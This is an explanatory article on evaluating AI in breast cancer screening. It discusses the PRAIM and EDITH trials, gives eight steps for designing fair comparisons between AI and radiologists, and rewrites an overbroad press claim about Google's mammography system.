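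More than half of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of these rose by 68%. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, and the confidence interval for that increase includes zero. Since many in situ cancers would never cause harm, detecting one more cancer per 1,000 women may benefit women less than it appears to.

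### The trial that is now under way

The UK's EDITH trial is the best available example of a comparison designed to inform a decision. Its control is current double reading, the arrangement the NHS might replace. The trial randomly assigns clinic days to three arms, in which women get double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI that sorts cases before people read them. Each centre runs all three arms with one AI product, which the organisers also assign at random.

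The ISRCTN entry specifies in advance that one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women counts as a meaningful gain, and that the recall rate is noninferior if it rises by no more than two per 1,000. The five-percentage-point margin in the Google studies would have allowed about 50 extra recalls per 1,000.

By those criteria, the London team with Google's system would do well on recalls, making about three fewer per 1,000 women than the human team. It would fall far short on detection, finding about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000.

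An AI-assisted service that finds the same cancers with fewer readers would miss the trial's target for detection, but it is less clear whether that would count as failure. 张 reports that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present method, and such a service would meet that condition. The trial's target suits a decision about finding more cancer, while the NHS's condition suits one about coping with fewer radiologists.

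Results are years away, as enrolment is due to last until November 2028. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start in April, and the register later listed May 2026 as the planned date for enrolling the first women. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and the final one only after another round of screening. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

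### How to design or judge a comparison

The steps below suit a hospital, a company or a reader faced with someone else's claim.

1. Write down the decision. "Should this service drop its second reader?" has an answer that a study can find. "Is AI better than radiologists?" doesn't.

2. Choose the baseline that the decision would replace, with its usual tools, time and colleagues. If a firm would otherwise hire a contractor, the baseline is a contractor who can search the web and revise a first draft.

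3. Give all sides the same cases and the same reference standard, and count the cases that the model can't handle. In EDITH, a woman with implants gets two human readers but stays in the group to which chance assigned her. Conditions should match as well. Warren and colleagues could have taken the human team's final decisions from the archive, but they had specialists arbitrate those cases again, so that any effect of being in an experiment would fall on both teams.

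4. Fix the threshold and the margins before seeing the results, and state the margins in units that someone can weigh, such as recalls per 1,000 women.

5. Describe the people and the conditions they worked under, including any time limit. Wei and colleagues offer a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and the STREAM standard for biology and chemistry tests has similar requirements.

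6. Report more than one baseline, with uncertainty and plain counts. A single expert and a joint decision together reveal far more than either alone. Counts guard against impressive percentages. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) is a sponsored article about a Scottish study in which the increase came to 11 cancers.

7. Publish results for subgroups, but don't lean on the small ones. On Siemens machines, the London team with AI found 5.7 points fewer of the cancers than the human team. There were only 35 such cancers, so the gap may be chance. It still deserves a follow-up, because Siemens images made up 0.9% of the system's training data and Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the British programme.

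8. Follow each case through to the final decision, then measure again where the model will work. Kelly and colleagues checked recall rates after two weeks in the clinic and found that their thresholds no longer fitted.

Few studies will manage all eight, and some failures matter more than others. A missing subgroup leaves a gap in the evidence, but a baseline that doesn't match the decision can make even a large, careful study nearly useless for that decision.

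### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Imperial College London claimed in the title of its announcement of the British results that Google's AI "can match or exceed radiologists". O'Hare adds in the text that the AI "had fewer false positives" and recalled fewer women having their first scan. Both statements are correct if they refer to first scans. But most readers would probably take the statement about false positives to cover all the women, and across that whole group the AI produced about 1,000 more false positives than the first readers did.

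A version that keeps to what the studies found might run:

On old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services, Google's system flagged 54% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months. The first reader flagged 44%, and the services caught about 47% in their final decisions. The system recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader and 4.0% for the final decisions, although it recalled fewer of those attending for the first time. In a separate experiment with records from two London services, the system replaced the second reader. After arbitration, the human reader and the system together found about as many cancers as two human readers, with 46% fewer readings and 53% more arbitrations.

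That is too long for a headline. A short version can cover only one decision, and the NHS has to decide whether to replace the second reader, so the headline could be "AI as second reader matches two human readers in a test on London mammograms."
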